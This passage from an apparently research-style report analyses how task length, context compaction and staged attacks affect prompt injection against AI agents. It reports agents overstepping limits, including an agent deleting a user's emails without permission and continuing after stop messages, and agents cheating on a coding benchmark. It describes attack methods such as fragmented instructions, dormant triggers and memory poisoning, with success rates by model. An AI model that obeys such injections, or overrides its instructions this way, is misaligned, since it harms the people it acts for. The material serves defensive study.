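This is the best evidence that a single injection is less effective in a longer task. Nearly all the decline occurs between one job and two or three. After that, the intervals overlap, so the results are no reason to expect susceptibility to keep falling as tasks grow to fifty or a hundred steps.

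Li and colleagues found a different pattern when they sorted GPT-4o's results on AgentDyn by the number of steps per task. The ASR was highest at about six steps and lower for shorter and longer tasks. The agent's success rate on its legitimate work fell steadily from 100% at two steps to 23.6% above ten. They suggest that attacks may work best at a particular context length.

That peak is hard to interpret. The ASR includes runs in which the agent never read the injection, so exposure could be rising with length while something else lowers the ASR. The benchmark also has only 60 user tasks, so there are few at each length. Since the shopping tasks are the longest, the peak may partly reflect which kinds of task take six steps.

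One comparison points the other way. Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injections, had an ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn, whose tasks are about twice as long. But the benchmarks differ in much more than length. AgentDyn includes harmless instructions that the agent has to follow, which may make hostile ones harder to recognize.

### Why an injection might lose force in a longer task

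Tasks that end early explain most of Rashidi's result, and may explain why the attack success rate falls again in AgentDyn's longest tasks. An agent that fails three quarters of its tasks may often give up or go off track before it reaches the injection. But early endings cannot explain the results for short and long programming tasks, because Guo and colleagues counted only injections the agent had read.

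Dilution is another possibility. A longer task surrounds the injection with more harmless text, which might draw the model's attention away from it. In *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, injections tended to be weaker when ordinary task text surrounded them. Results from GPT-5.4 also fit this explanation. When it read an injection and the attack failed, it had ignored the instruction 66.8% of the time and explicitly refused it the other 33.2%. Rashidi proposes a related idea, that an agent that has already read several harmless results understands its task better and is more likely to treat a stray instruction as noise.

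However, more text alone does not seem to weaken an injection. Guo and colleagues found only a weak relation between a file's length and whether an injection in it succeeded, and with 15 files that relation could easily be chance (p = 0.22). In the reading-order test, too, an injection that the agent read fourth, after three other sources, did no worse than one it read second.

Very long documents give little protection either. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. A plain instruction in a research paper got Llama 3.1 8B, a small model acting as a reviewer, to give the paper a top rating every time. One standard attack also succeeded every time against an 8B version of Meta SecAlign, which has an attack success rate close to 0% on short tests. These models read one document and wrote one answer, so they were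 not agents. Still, if dilution were strong, these attacks should have failed more often.

Weaker performance on hard tasks could also lower the attack success rate, because an agent that struggles with its own task may also struggle to carry out the attacker's instructions. In *ANGLER*, agents engaged with 52.4% of malicious pop-ups, but the attacker reached the final goal in only 17.1% of cases. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o had tried to carry out the injection in 18.0% of the failed attacks where it had read it. For GPT-5.4 that figure was zero. So inability may account for some of the failed attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDyn, but it is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4.

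The hardest explanation to rule out is that short and long tasks differ in ways other than length. What the user asks for, for example, can greatly change the result. In *VPI-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of runs when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so an injected request to send another fits in. The difference between these two rates is much larger than any effect of length in these studies.

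Guo and colleagues limited this problem by building long tasks from the same kind of jobs as the short ones, but joining jobs changes the mix of files. Each project has one README and one to-do list, however many jobs it contains, while the number of code and data files grows. If the reported average gives every file equal weight, the averages for each kind of file imply a conditional ASR of about 15% for a project with a README, a to-do list and two other files. With eight other files it would be about 11%, even though the agent is no more resistant to an injection in any given file. The joined tasks also begin by asking the agent to look over the project and its documentation, which the single jobs may not have done. The drop from 23.8% to 10.7% may therefore overstate the effect of length itself.

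A cleaner experiment would keep the task and injection the same but add harmless steps before the agent reads the injection. Rashidi suggests padding the context this way. Each version would need several runs, because Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same task can have different outcomes up to 35% of the time when the model reasons before it acts.

### More injections at a lower risk each

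Even if the lower rate is entirely due to length, it does not make long tasks safe. If the measured rates for programming tasks are accurate, an agent that reads one injection has a 23.8% chance of obeying it in a short task and a 10.7% chance in a long one. If the agent reads two injections in the long task and responds to each independently, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.893², or 20%. With three, the chance is 1 − 0.893³, or 29%, which is higher than for one injection in the short task.

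An injection is about 2.2 times as likely to succeed in a short task as in a long one. When injections are rare, a long task is therefore riskier if it exposes the agent to more than about 2.2 times as many of them. The long programming tasks contain four or five times as many jobs as the short ones. If the amount of outside text grows in proportion to the number of jobs, their total risk is about twice as high.

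Suppose the same rates held for purchasing, and 1 in 1,000 pages carried an injection. An agent that compares suppliers on five pages would have about a 0.12% risk of obeying an injection. In the forty-page supplier task, the risk would be about 0.43%, or three and a half times as high, even though the agent is less than half as likely to obey each injection.

The manager could also split the forty pages into eight tasks of five pages. At the short-task rate, their combined risk would be about 0.95%, more than twice that of the single long task. Because the tasks in the experiment differ so much, it would be unwise to prefer long tasks on this basis. But the calculation does show that total risk is the right measure for deciding whether to give an agent more to read, while risk per page is the right measure for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of reading.

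The 29% figure also assumes that the three injections succeed or fail independently. It would drop to 10.7% if the agent always treated them alike. If they are parts of one coordinated attack, extra steps can help the attacker, as the tests in "Attacks spread over many steps or sessions" show.

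## How a long context changes the way a model keeps to its rules

Whether an agent resists an injection depends partly on the rules it already follows. Some come from training, such as refusing to help with fraud, and others exist only in the context, such as the manager's two-week limit on delivery. If a long context weakens either kind, the agent may break its rules even without an attacker, and an attacker can more easily get it to do so. In tests so far, most models still refuse openly stated harmful requests in a long context. Rules that exist only in the context are more fragile, especially once the scaffold replaces the history with a summary.

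### Refusals in padded contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents still refuse harmful requests when irrelevant text fills the context. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with simulated tools, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. Each task came with step-by-step instructions so that failures would come from the added text, not the task's difficulty. They put 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of this text before or after the task. It was random tokens, fiction, articles on related topics, or other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore.

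The table shows what happened as random padding after the task grew from nothing to the longest amount tested.

| Model | Stated context limit | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | fell by 10 points |
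| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

Grok 4 Fast has two final figures because the paper's abstract gives about 10%, while its main text gives half the starting rate. Neither figure shows that the model became more dangerous, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, and its score on the harmful ones had also collapsed.

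GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusals is equally hard to attribute to greater caution, because its performance on harmless tasks fell sharply over the same range of context lengths. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals. The model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its performance was still falling.

Padding was more harmful when it came after the task than before it, at least in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. This is a problem for agents because their tool results accumulate after the user's request. GPT-4.1-nano handled fiction and articles better than random tokens, so the table probably overstates the effect of ordinary web pages. Padding made up of other tasks was the most disruptive.

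Some refusals also came late, after the agent had used a tool. These made up a larger share of refusals in long contexts, particularly for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses this late may already have looked up private data or sent a message.

### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

In the padding tests, the harmful request was always explicit. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared this with requests whose harmful aim the model has to infer. They inserted each of 100 harmful requests into text from books. In one version the request appeared whole. In three others they split it into two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the full aim. Every version ended with the same neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts.

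They tested 15 models. An automated judge scored the answers, and an answer counted as unsafe only if it got the highest score for fulfilling the harmful request. The table gives the average share of safe answers.

| Added text | Request stated openly | Aim split into fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Splitting the request lowered performance by 45 percentage points before any text was added. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by 5 points when the request was whole and 13 when it was in fragments, with nearly all of the drop in the first 16,000 tokens. Having to infer the request's aim therefore reduced performance much more than the added length did.

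Even the 5-point loss comes mostly from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which went from 100% safe answers to 55%. The other 14 models still averaged 97% at 64,000 tokens. The 13-point loss also varies a lot between models. Averaged over the three kinds of fragments, the share of safe answers fell from 91% to 40% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 85% to 78% for GPT-5.2. For Qwen3-Next it rose from 44% to 60%.

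Length may not explain all of the 13 points either. Without added text, the fragments are next to each other, but in the long versions they are at random places in a book. The added text therefore increases both the total length and the distance between the fragments, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The models could usually infer a request's aim from its pieces. When Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b identified the aim in 95% to 100% of cases. It seems to have identified the harmful aims too, but often failed to treat them as harmful.

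gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers more often when it reasoned more before answering. With low reasoning effort, it gave safe answers to 72% of the split requests with no added text and 12% with 64,000 tokens added. With high effort, it gave safe answers to 92% and 63%, so the effect of length shrank from 60 percentage points to 29. These tests asked for a single answer and involved no tools. An agent that gathers its text page by page could also encounter fragments of a request, and an attacker could place them on purpose (see "Attacks spread over many steps or sessions").

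### How tool descriptions weaken refusal

An agent's context also differs from a chatbot's in what it contains. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot, but 3% when its context also included an agent's instructions and tool descriptions.

To find the cause, Pan and colleagues looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Earlier research had found a direction in these activations associated with refusal. They scored each request by how far its activations pointed in that direction, then calculated the probability that a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one. A probability of 1 means the scores separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

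| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chatbot, padded to about the agent's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent, tool descriptions in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent, same descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, JSON with meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Padding the chatbot's input lowered the score by at most 0.034, while the full agent input lowered it by 0.106 to 0.187. Scaffolds normally describe tools in JSON, a format of brackets and labeled fields. Rewriting those descriptions in plain text with the same information recovered between half and four fifths of the loss from the full agent input. Replacing the words with nonsense but keeping the JSON format recovered little or nothing. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate JSON with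 taking action.

They then subtracted the change that JSON causes in Llama's activations to test its effect on behavior. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, although 7.5% of the outputs became unusable. In another test, four models judged whether each request was safe before acting on it. On average, they refused 45.0% of harmful requests when the tools were described in JSON and 70.6% when they were described in plain text. GPT-5.4-mini, however, refused more often with JSON (66.4% against 57.4%).

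This is good evidence that a context's content can matter more than its length, but only for short contexts. The padding was as long as an ordinary agent prompt, which is far shorter than 200,000 tokens, and Pan and colleagues measured its effect on activations, not on refusals. Tool descriptions are also normally in the context from the first step, so the weakness they cause would be present in a two-step task as well as a fifty-step one.

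### Attention to early instructions

The usual explanation for why length itself might matter is that attention to early instructions gets spread over more text. When a language model computes its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. The model does this many times in parallel, and each time the weights add up to 1, so every new page competes with the instructions for a fixed total. If the model weighted all tokens equally, an instruction of P tokens followed by t tokens of other text would receive a share of

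P / (P + t)

If a model spread its attention equally over all tokens, the manager's three sentences, at 60 tokens, would get 2.9% of it after one page of 2,000 tokens and 0.075% after forty pages. Real models weight tokens unequally and can pick out a relevant sentence from a long text, but their total attention is still limited. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that chatbots followed their system prompt less closely after a few rounds of conversation, and proposed that the prompt's shrinking share of attention was the cause.

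Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the idea in small open models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model read the same human-written text twice, each time after a different prompt, so any remaining difference in its activations had to come from the prompt. In the deeper layers, this difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−0.6), where t is the amount of text after the prompt. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Artificially increasing attention to the prompt stopped or reversed the decline, which supports the explanation.

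But the texts were only about 2,000 tokens long, and a fainter trace of the prompt doesn't have to mean that the model disobeys it. Xiang also warns that attention weights alone are misleading, because models often give a lot of weight to the first token even though it carries little information. In normal use, much of what a chatbot writes reflects its instructions, which helps keep them present in the text. An agent reading forty suppliers' pages gets less of this help, since most of its context was written by people who never saw the manager's request.

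*LongGuard* (2026) found a similar effect in models that screen text for unsafe content. As the surrounding text grew, it drew attention away from the unsafe passage. When the researchers repeated the passage throughout the text, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than it had at 250. This suggests that the effect depends on the passage's share of the context rather than the total length.

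As its context grows, a model can break some rules more often while still following others. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had 12 models work through a software fault and gave them eight formatting rules near the start. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at the fifth turn, 33% at the sixteenth and 20% at the twenty-fifth, but it included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban fell from 60% to 10%, while Gemma 4 never used bullet points in this version of the test.

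Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade and requirements last, but the detailed results are more mixed. In Mistral, the bans on bullet points and code blocks weakened a lot, but the other three bans held in at least 87% of runs. Qwen often left out a required closing marker at every length. The models also saw their own earlier responses, so one bullet point may have encouraged the next (see "How an agent's own errors build on each other"). Gamage did not test whether more serious rules, such as a ban on sharing passwords, fade at the same rate.

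In another version, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing cloud-computing tools, and violations generally increased. A control with descriptions of neutral monitoring tools, at least as long, produced 38% of that increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. As in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, length explained less than content did. However, both sets of descriptions were in JSON, so the difference here came from their meaning, not their format. The two studies measured different things, so both findings could be correct.

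### What a summary leaves out

Weaker attention to a rule at least leaves the rule in the context. Compaction can remove it altogether. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

1. After each turn, the scaffold checks how many tokens the context contains. It typically starts compaction when the context reaches 90% to 95% of the model's limit.
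2. It asks the model to summarize the work so far, including any constraints that should stay in force.
3. It discards the history and starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the new context fills up, the model summarizes again, working partly from its first summary.

After summarization, the agent still has the system prompt but only the parts of the manager's request that the summary repeats. Suppose the manager also told the agent to ask before placing the order. If the first summary reads "find the cheapest supplier and order 2,000 boxes", the agent can't recover the restriction, and later summaries won't contain it either.

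Salle and colleagues measured how many of a request's rules were missing from the summaries agents wrote when they compacted their context. The agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write original code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Some of that increase may come from the mix of models, because the models that compact often enough to reach a tenth summary may also be the ones that drop the most rules. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

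Frequent compaction had little effect on how well most of the models did the work, since an agent can reread its own files to see what it was building. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would therefore miss the loss of the rules. But the lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because they started cheating before the first compaction.

The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. The summaries dropped 19% of the users' 269 instructions. They dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

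Summaries lose more of a conversation's restrictions as the conversation gets longer. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted restrictions into existing conversations, then had several systems summarize those conversations. In conversations between users and agents, up to about 90% of the restrictions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, the open model gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two summary prompts. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each had to cover up to ten times as much text.

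Across all the systems and settings, only 17% of the restrictions survived, far fewer than the 81% in the real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, included two simple methods that kept almost nothing, and built many of their histories by joining separate conversations, which can easily make an instruction from the first conversation look out of date.

### From a lost instruction to a forbidden action

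In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent, which ran on the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, began deleting emails anyway. Willison quotes Yue as explaining that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

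Fortune (2026) reported that speakers discussed the case at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. One of them said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it attempted to delete emails.

Compaction may not have been the only cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but may have missed some. The agent also carried on after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop. The loss of the first instruction cannot explain this, unless the later messages didn't reach the model in time.

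Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and simulated emails. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without permission in any of 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a neutral message to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100. The summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary left the restriction out (37%). Losing the restriction made a violation much more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing.

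Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same 30% violation rate in a broader test with seven models and nine rules, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while it still had the full context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, violation rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19% and GPT-5.4-mini at 41%. These rates depend on the summary's length. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the average violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

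Chen also tested whether the violations came from the length of the context or from deletion of the rule. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when the rule was put back into that summary. Deletion explains the whole effect at this length, but 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out weaker attention to the rule in a context of 100,000 tokens.

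Whether an agent keeps to its rules can depend more on the model that writes its summaries than on the model that acts on them. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. A scaffold that uses a different model to write the summaries can therefore make a careful agent less reliable.

Compaction raised violations by only 6 points for rules that models also learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, but by 50 points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. The manager's conditions are of the second type, since a model doesn't learn in training that these boxes must arrive within two weeks or that it needs approval before ordering them.

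## Attacks spread over many steps or sessions

A long task also allows a staged attack, in which the attacker spreads the parts over several steps, sources or sessions, so that no single text has to contain the whole instruction. In the supplier task, one seller might control a price list, a delivery page and an emailed quote, and the agent may read all three. If the price list mentions the firm's "existing account" with this seller, the agent may take that claim as fact by the time the email repeats it. Long-term memory can then carry the claim into later sessions.

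In tests, staged attacks often succeed where a single injection fails. It is harder to tell how much task length contributes, because most of these attacks also adapt to the agent as they go.

### Five types of long attack

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested attacks that unfold over many turns, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. One model plans each attack, another writes the hostile text and revises it as the agent responds, and a third judges whether the attack has worked. There are five types:

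- **Intent hijacking:** over several messages, the user talks the agent into a harmful task that it would refuse if asked directly.
- **Tool chaining:** the user asks for a series of actions that look harmless one at a time but do harm together.
- **Task injection:** planted texts lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through intermediate steps that seem to connect them.
- **Objective drifting:** planted texts gradually replace the user's aim with a different one.
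- **Memory poisoning:** planted texts put false information in the agent's long-term memory, which later makes a harmful action look acceptable.

In intent hijacking and tool chaining, the attacker is the user, so these results are weak evidence about manipulation through text written by strangers. The last column of the table averages only the other three attack types.

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning | Average without user attacks |
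|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 48.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 34.6% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 14.7% |

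Tool chaining, one of the user attacks, was the most successful type against every model, so leaving out the user attacks lowers all the averages. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average drops from 28.9% to 14.7%. Jiang and colleagues report an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but that figure matches the average without task injection, and the average across all five types is 60.2%. All six models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist these attacks better.

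### One injection compared with several

To test the effect of staging an attack, Jiang and colleagues compared task injection with a single standard message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Model | Single injection | Staged injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
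| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The staged attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 ten times as often as the single message did, so testing with only the single message would make the model look almost immune. Staging made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, and neither attack ever worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, the two attacks differ in more than the number of steps. The single message uses standard wording that models may have learned to resist, while in the staged attack, the attacker writes new wording for each case and revises it after seeing what the agent does.

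The success rate also rose with the number of turns the attacker could use. Task injection against GPT-4o went from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five, and against Qwen 3 it leveled off at about 90% by the third turn. Part of this rise is expected, because an attacker with five turns can do everything an attacker with three can. Extra rounds of revising the text helped less than extra turns, which suggests that better wording does not fully explain the rise. But each turn gives the attacker both another planted text and another look at the agent's response. To isolate the effect of length, testers would have to write all the texts in advance, then show them to the agent either together or spread over many steps.

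### Shifting the agent's aim with small nudges

Objective drifting can change how an agent pursues its task without giving it a separate one. In one test scenario, a user tells a shopping agent to favor low prices, and the attacker adds text promoting something else, such as a particular brand, to product descriptions and search results. Each addition looks like ordinary marketing. In the supplier task, page after page might stress the reliability of premium boxes until the agent gives price less weight than the manager wanted.

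A model can resist injected tasks yet be vulnerable to this kind of influence, or the reverse. GPT-5.1 resisted task injection far better than Llama 3.1 did (21.5% against 86.6%) but was slightly more vulnerable to objective drifting (73.7% against 67.4%). Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to task injection (43.1%) than to drifting (15.8%). One possible reason is that a model can learn to spot commands in outside text without becoming more skeptical of claims about what matters.

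These results don't show that many mild nudges work better than one strong one. Some of the planted texts were fairly blunt, claiming authority or redefining the task. Agents can also lose sight of their goal without an attacker (see "How an agent drifts from its goal"), so the attacker may not have caused all of the change.

### Instructions in fragments

An attacker can also split one instruction into pieces. The tests by Fu and colleagues showed that models that refuse a harmful request stated openly may answer it when they have to assemble it from fragments. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied this to injections. They split each hostile instruction into two incomplete pieces, placed them in a long outside text, and added a cue for the agent to combine them. An automated attacker then revised the pieces and the cue, running the target agent up to 129 times for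 each attack.

The tests covered seven models on email, GitHub and Slack tasks. Attacks split into revised fragments, with 8,000 tokens of filler around them, succeeded 61.4% of the time. A complete instruction, revised in the same way but without filler, succeeded 32.8% of the time. Unrevised fragments succeeded only 5.1% of the time, so most of the effect depends on the attacker being able to practice on the same kind of agent.

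To separate the effect of fragments from the effect of filler, Lee and colleagues tested all four combinations on four of the models.

| Instruction | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| In fragments | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Filler slightly weakened complete instructions, which fits the weak dilution effect in earlier sections, but fragments worked only with filler. It is unclear why fragments failed in all 324 cases without filler, when complete instructions often worked without it. The 75.3% rate is higher than a typical model's because these were the four models on which fragmentation had helped most.

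Another control removed pieces from successful attacks. The cue alone never worked, and the cue with one piece worked in 0% to 29% of runs, depending on the model and setting. The agents were therefore mostly combining information from both pieces.

The attacker supplied the filler, so this experiment tests long documents rather than long tasks. A variant that put the pieces in separate tool results more closely resembles an agent reading page after page. In that variant, the attack succeeded in 40.7% of cases with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 61.4%, because the attacker also repeated each piece and added an opening text that encouraged the agent to connect related information.

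The effect of separating the pieces varied widely between models. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack success rate fell from 71.6% to 3.7% against Qwen 3.6 27B but rose from 58.0% to 70.4% against GPT-4.1. GPT-5.6 Luna was the most resistant. Attacks on it succeeded 8.6% of the time with the pieces in one document and 0% with them in separate results.

### Injections that cite the agent's own history

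As an agent works, it builds up a history of real events that an attacker can use to make a false instruction more plausible. Suppose the manager has mentioned that the last delivery came late. An injection could cite that delay as the reason to switch to another seller at once, even though the manager never approved the switch.

*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can read an earlier conversation, for instance through a malicious plugin, but cannot change it. The attacker picks a detail from the conversation and writes one injection around it. Against Qwen3.5-27B on AgentDojo, these injections succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard injection. The abstract gives the success rate as 67.4%, but in the results table that number is the share of user tasks the agent completed.

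Unlike the standard injection, these injections cited the conversation and used rhetoric that made the request sound more urgent or important. Han and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

| Wording | No history cited | History cited |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| More urgent or important | 38.0% | 44.6% |

Citing the conversation added 5 to 7 percentage points, while the rewording added 13 to 15. Without the number of cases behind each rate, we can't tell whether the smaller effect could be due to chance. The conversations were all only five messages long. A longer history would give an attacker more details to choose from, but this experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

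### Instructions that wait for a later request

Some injections tell the agent to act only when a certain situation comes up. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these dormant injections with immediate ones in 1,896 simulated cases. The agent read the planted text while handling one request, and the attack could succeed only while it handled a later, harmless one. In between, the text stayed in the conversation history, in long-term memory or in a saved skill (a set of instructions the agent keeps to reuse on similar tasks). The table gives average success rates for seven models.

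| Planted content | Immediate attack | Later, from conversation history | Later, from memory | Later, from a saved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Hidden instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False information, such as a wrong account number, was the most effective on average. The agent does what the user asks but uses the attacker's detail. A purchasing agent might order the right boxes from the right seller but send the payment to someone else.

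These averages don't isolate the effect of delay, because Li and colleagues wrote a different template for each kind of content and each storage location. They also combine models with very different results. GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% of the immediate instructions and none of those in its conversation history, but about 35% of those in its memory or skills.

A further test, using false information and Qwen3.5-Plus, isolated the effect of delay. As the gap between planting and trigger grew from 1 request to 20, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the planted text was in the conversation history, from 49.3% to 42.7% when it was in memory, and from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in skills. Each figure comes from about 150 runs, so the declines for memory and skills could be due to chance. Planted text in the history therefore seems to become less effective as more requests follow it, but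 it still worked in about two in five runs after 20 requests.

An attack that fails once may succeed later. In 41.0% of the runs where Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a hidden instruction to memory, the attack succeeded at the first opportunity. When the failed cases got a second opportunity in a new session, the total rose to 85.6%, with no further action by the attacker.

Dormant attacks can work with real tools as well as simulated ones. In the coding agent OpenCode, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each carried out about 40% of 150 dormant attacks, using real files, databases and web requests inside isolated workspaces.

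### Getting false content into memory

Memory poisoning requires the agent to save the attacker's text and act on it later. Results for the first step conflict. *Hidden in Memory* reported that outside content could get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save invented facts about a user. In an initial exploration, *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found it difficult to make two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, overwrite their memory files this way. The type of memory may explain the difference. A chat assistant's memory exists to collect facts about the user, while a coding agent's memory files contain standing rules that it may guard more carefully.

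In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a personal assistant saved material from an attack and whether it acted on it. The assistant loads its memory file at the start of every session. The researchers made 35 immediate attacks and 36 through memory, then gave the assistant five later sessions to act on anything it had saved.

| Model | Immediate attack succeeded | Agent saved the planted text | Agent acted on it in a later session |
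|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| GLM-5 | 34.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57.1% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

In this test, the memory attacks succeeded less often than the immediate ones for every model, the reverse of the average result for dormant injections. This is probably because the immediate attacks were much stronger here, with success rates of 23% to 60% rather than 8.8%. Whether delay appears to help an attacker therefore depends on the strength of the immediate attacks used for comparison.

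Once the text was in memory, most agents acted on it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so every time, but in only 3 and 8 cases respectively. GLM-5 was the exception because it often asked the user to confirm before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

Another 30 attacks tried to add a task to a list that the assistant checks on a timer, with no user present. These succeeded 83.3% of the time against Qwen3 235B, more often than the immediate attacks, but only 10.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.3% against GPT-5.4.

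### How long a poisoned memory lasts

Xu and colleagues found no steady decline over the five later sessions. Against GPT-5.4, for example, memory attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time in all five. But each session loaded the same memory and posed the same request, so there was little reason for the rate to change.

In normal use, an agent's memory keeps growing, and many systems retrieve only the entries that seem relevant to the current request. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. They planted text in one tool result in the first session, then followed its effects on later tasks over up to 60 sessions. In four of the systems, the agent did what the attacker wanted less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, the rate stayed at about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta always keeps a core part of its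 memory in the context.

When the agent retrieves a planted instruction from memory and follows it, the record of that session may also go into memory, creating a second copy of the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. They suggest that as these copies accumulate, they can make the instruction look like an established requirement.

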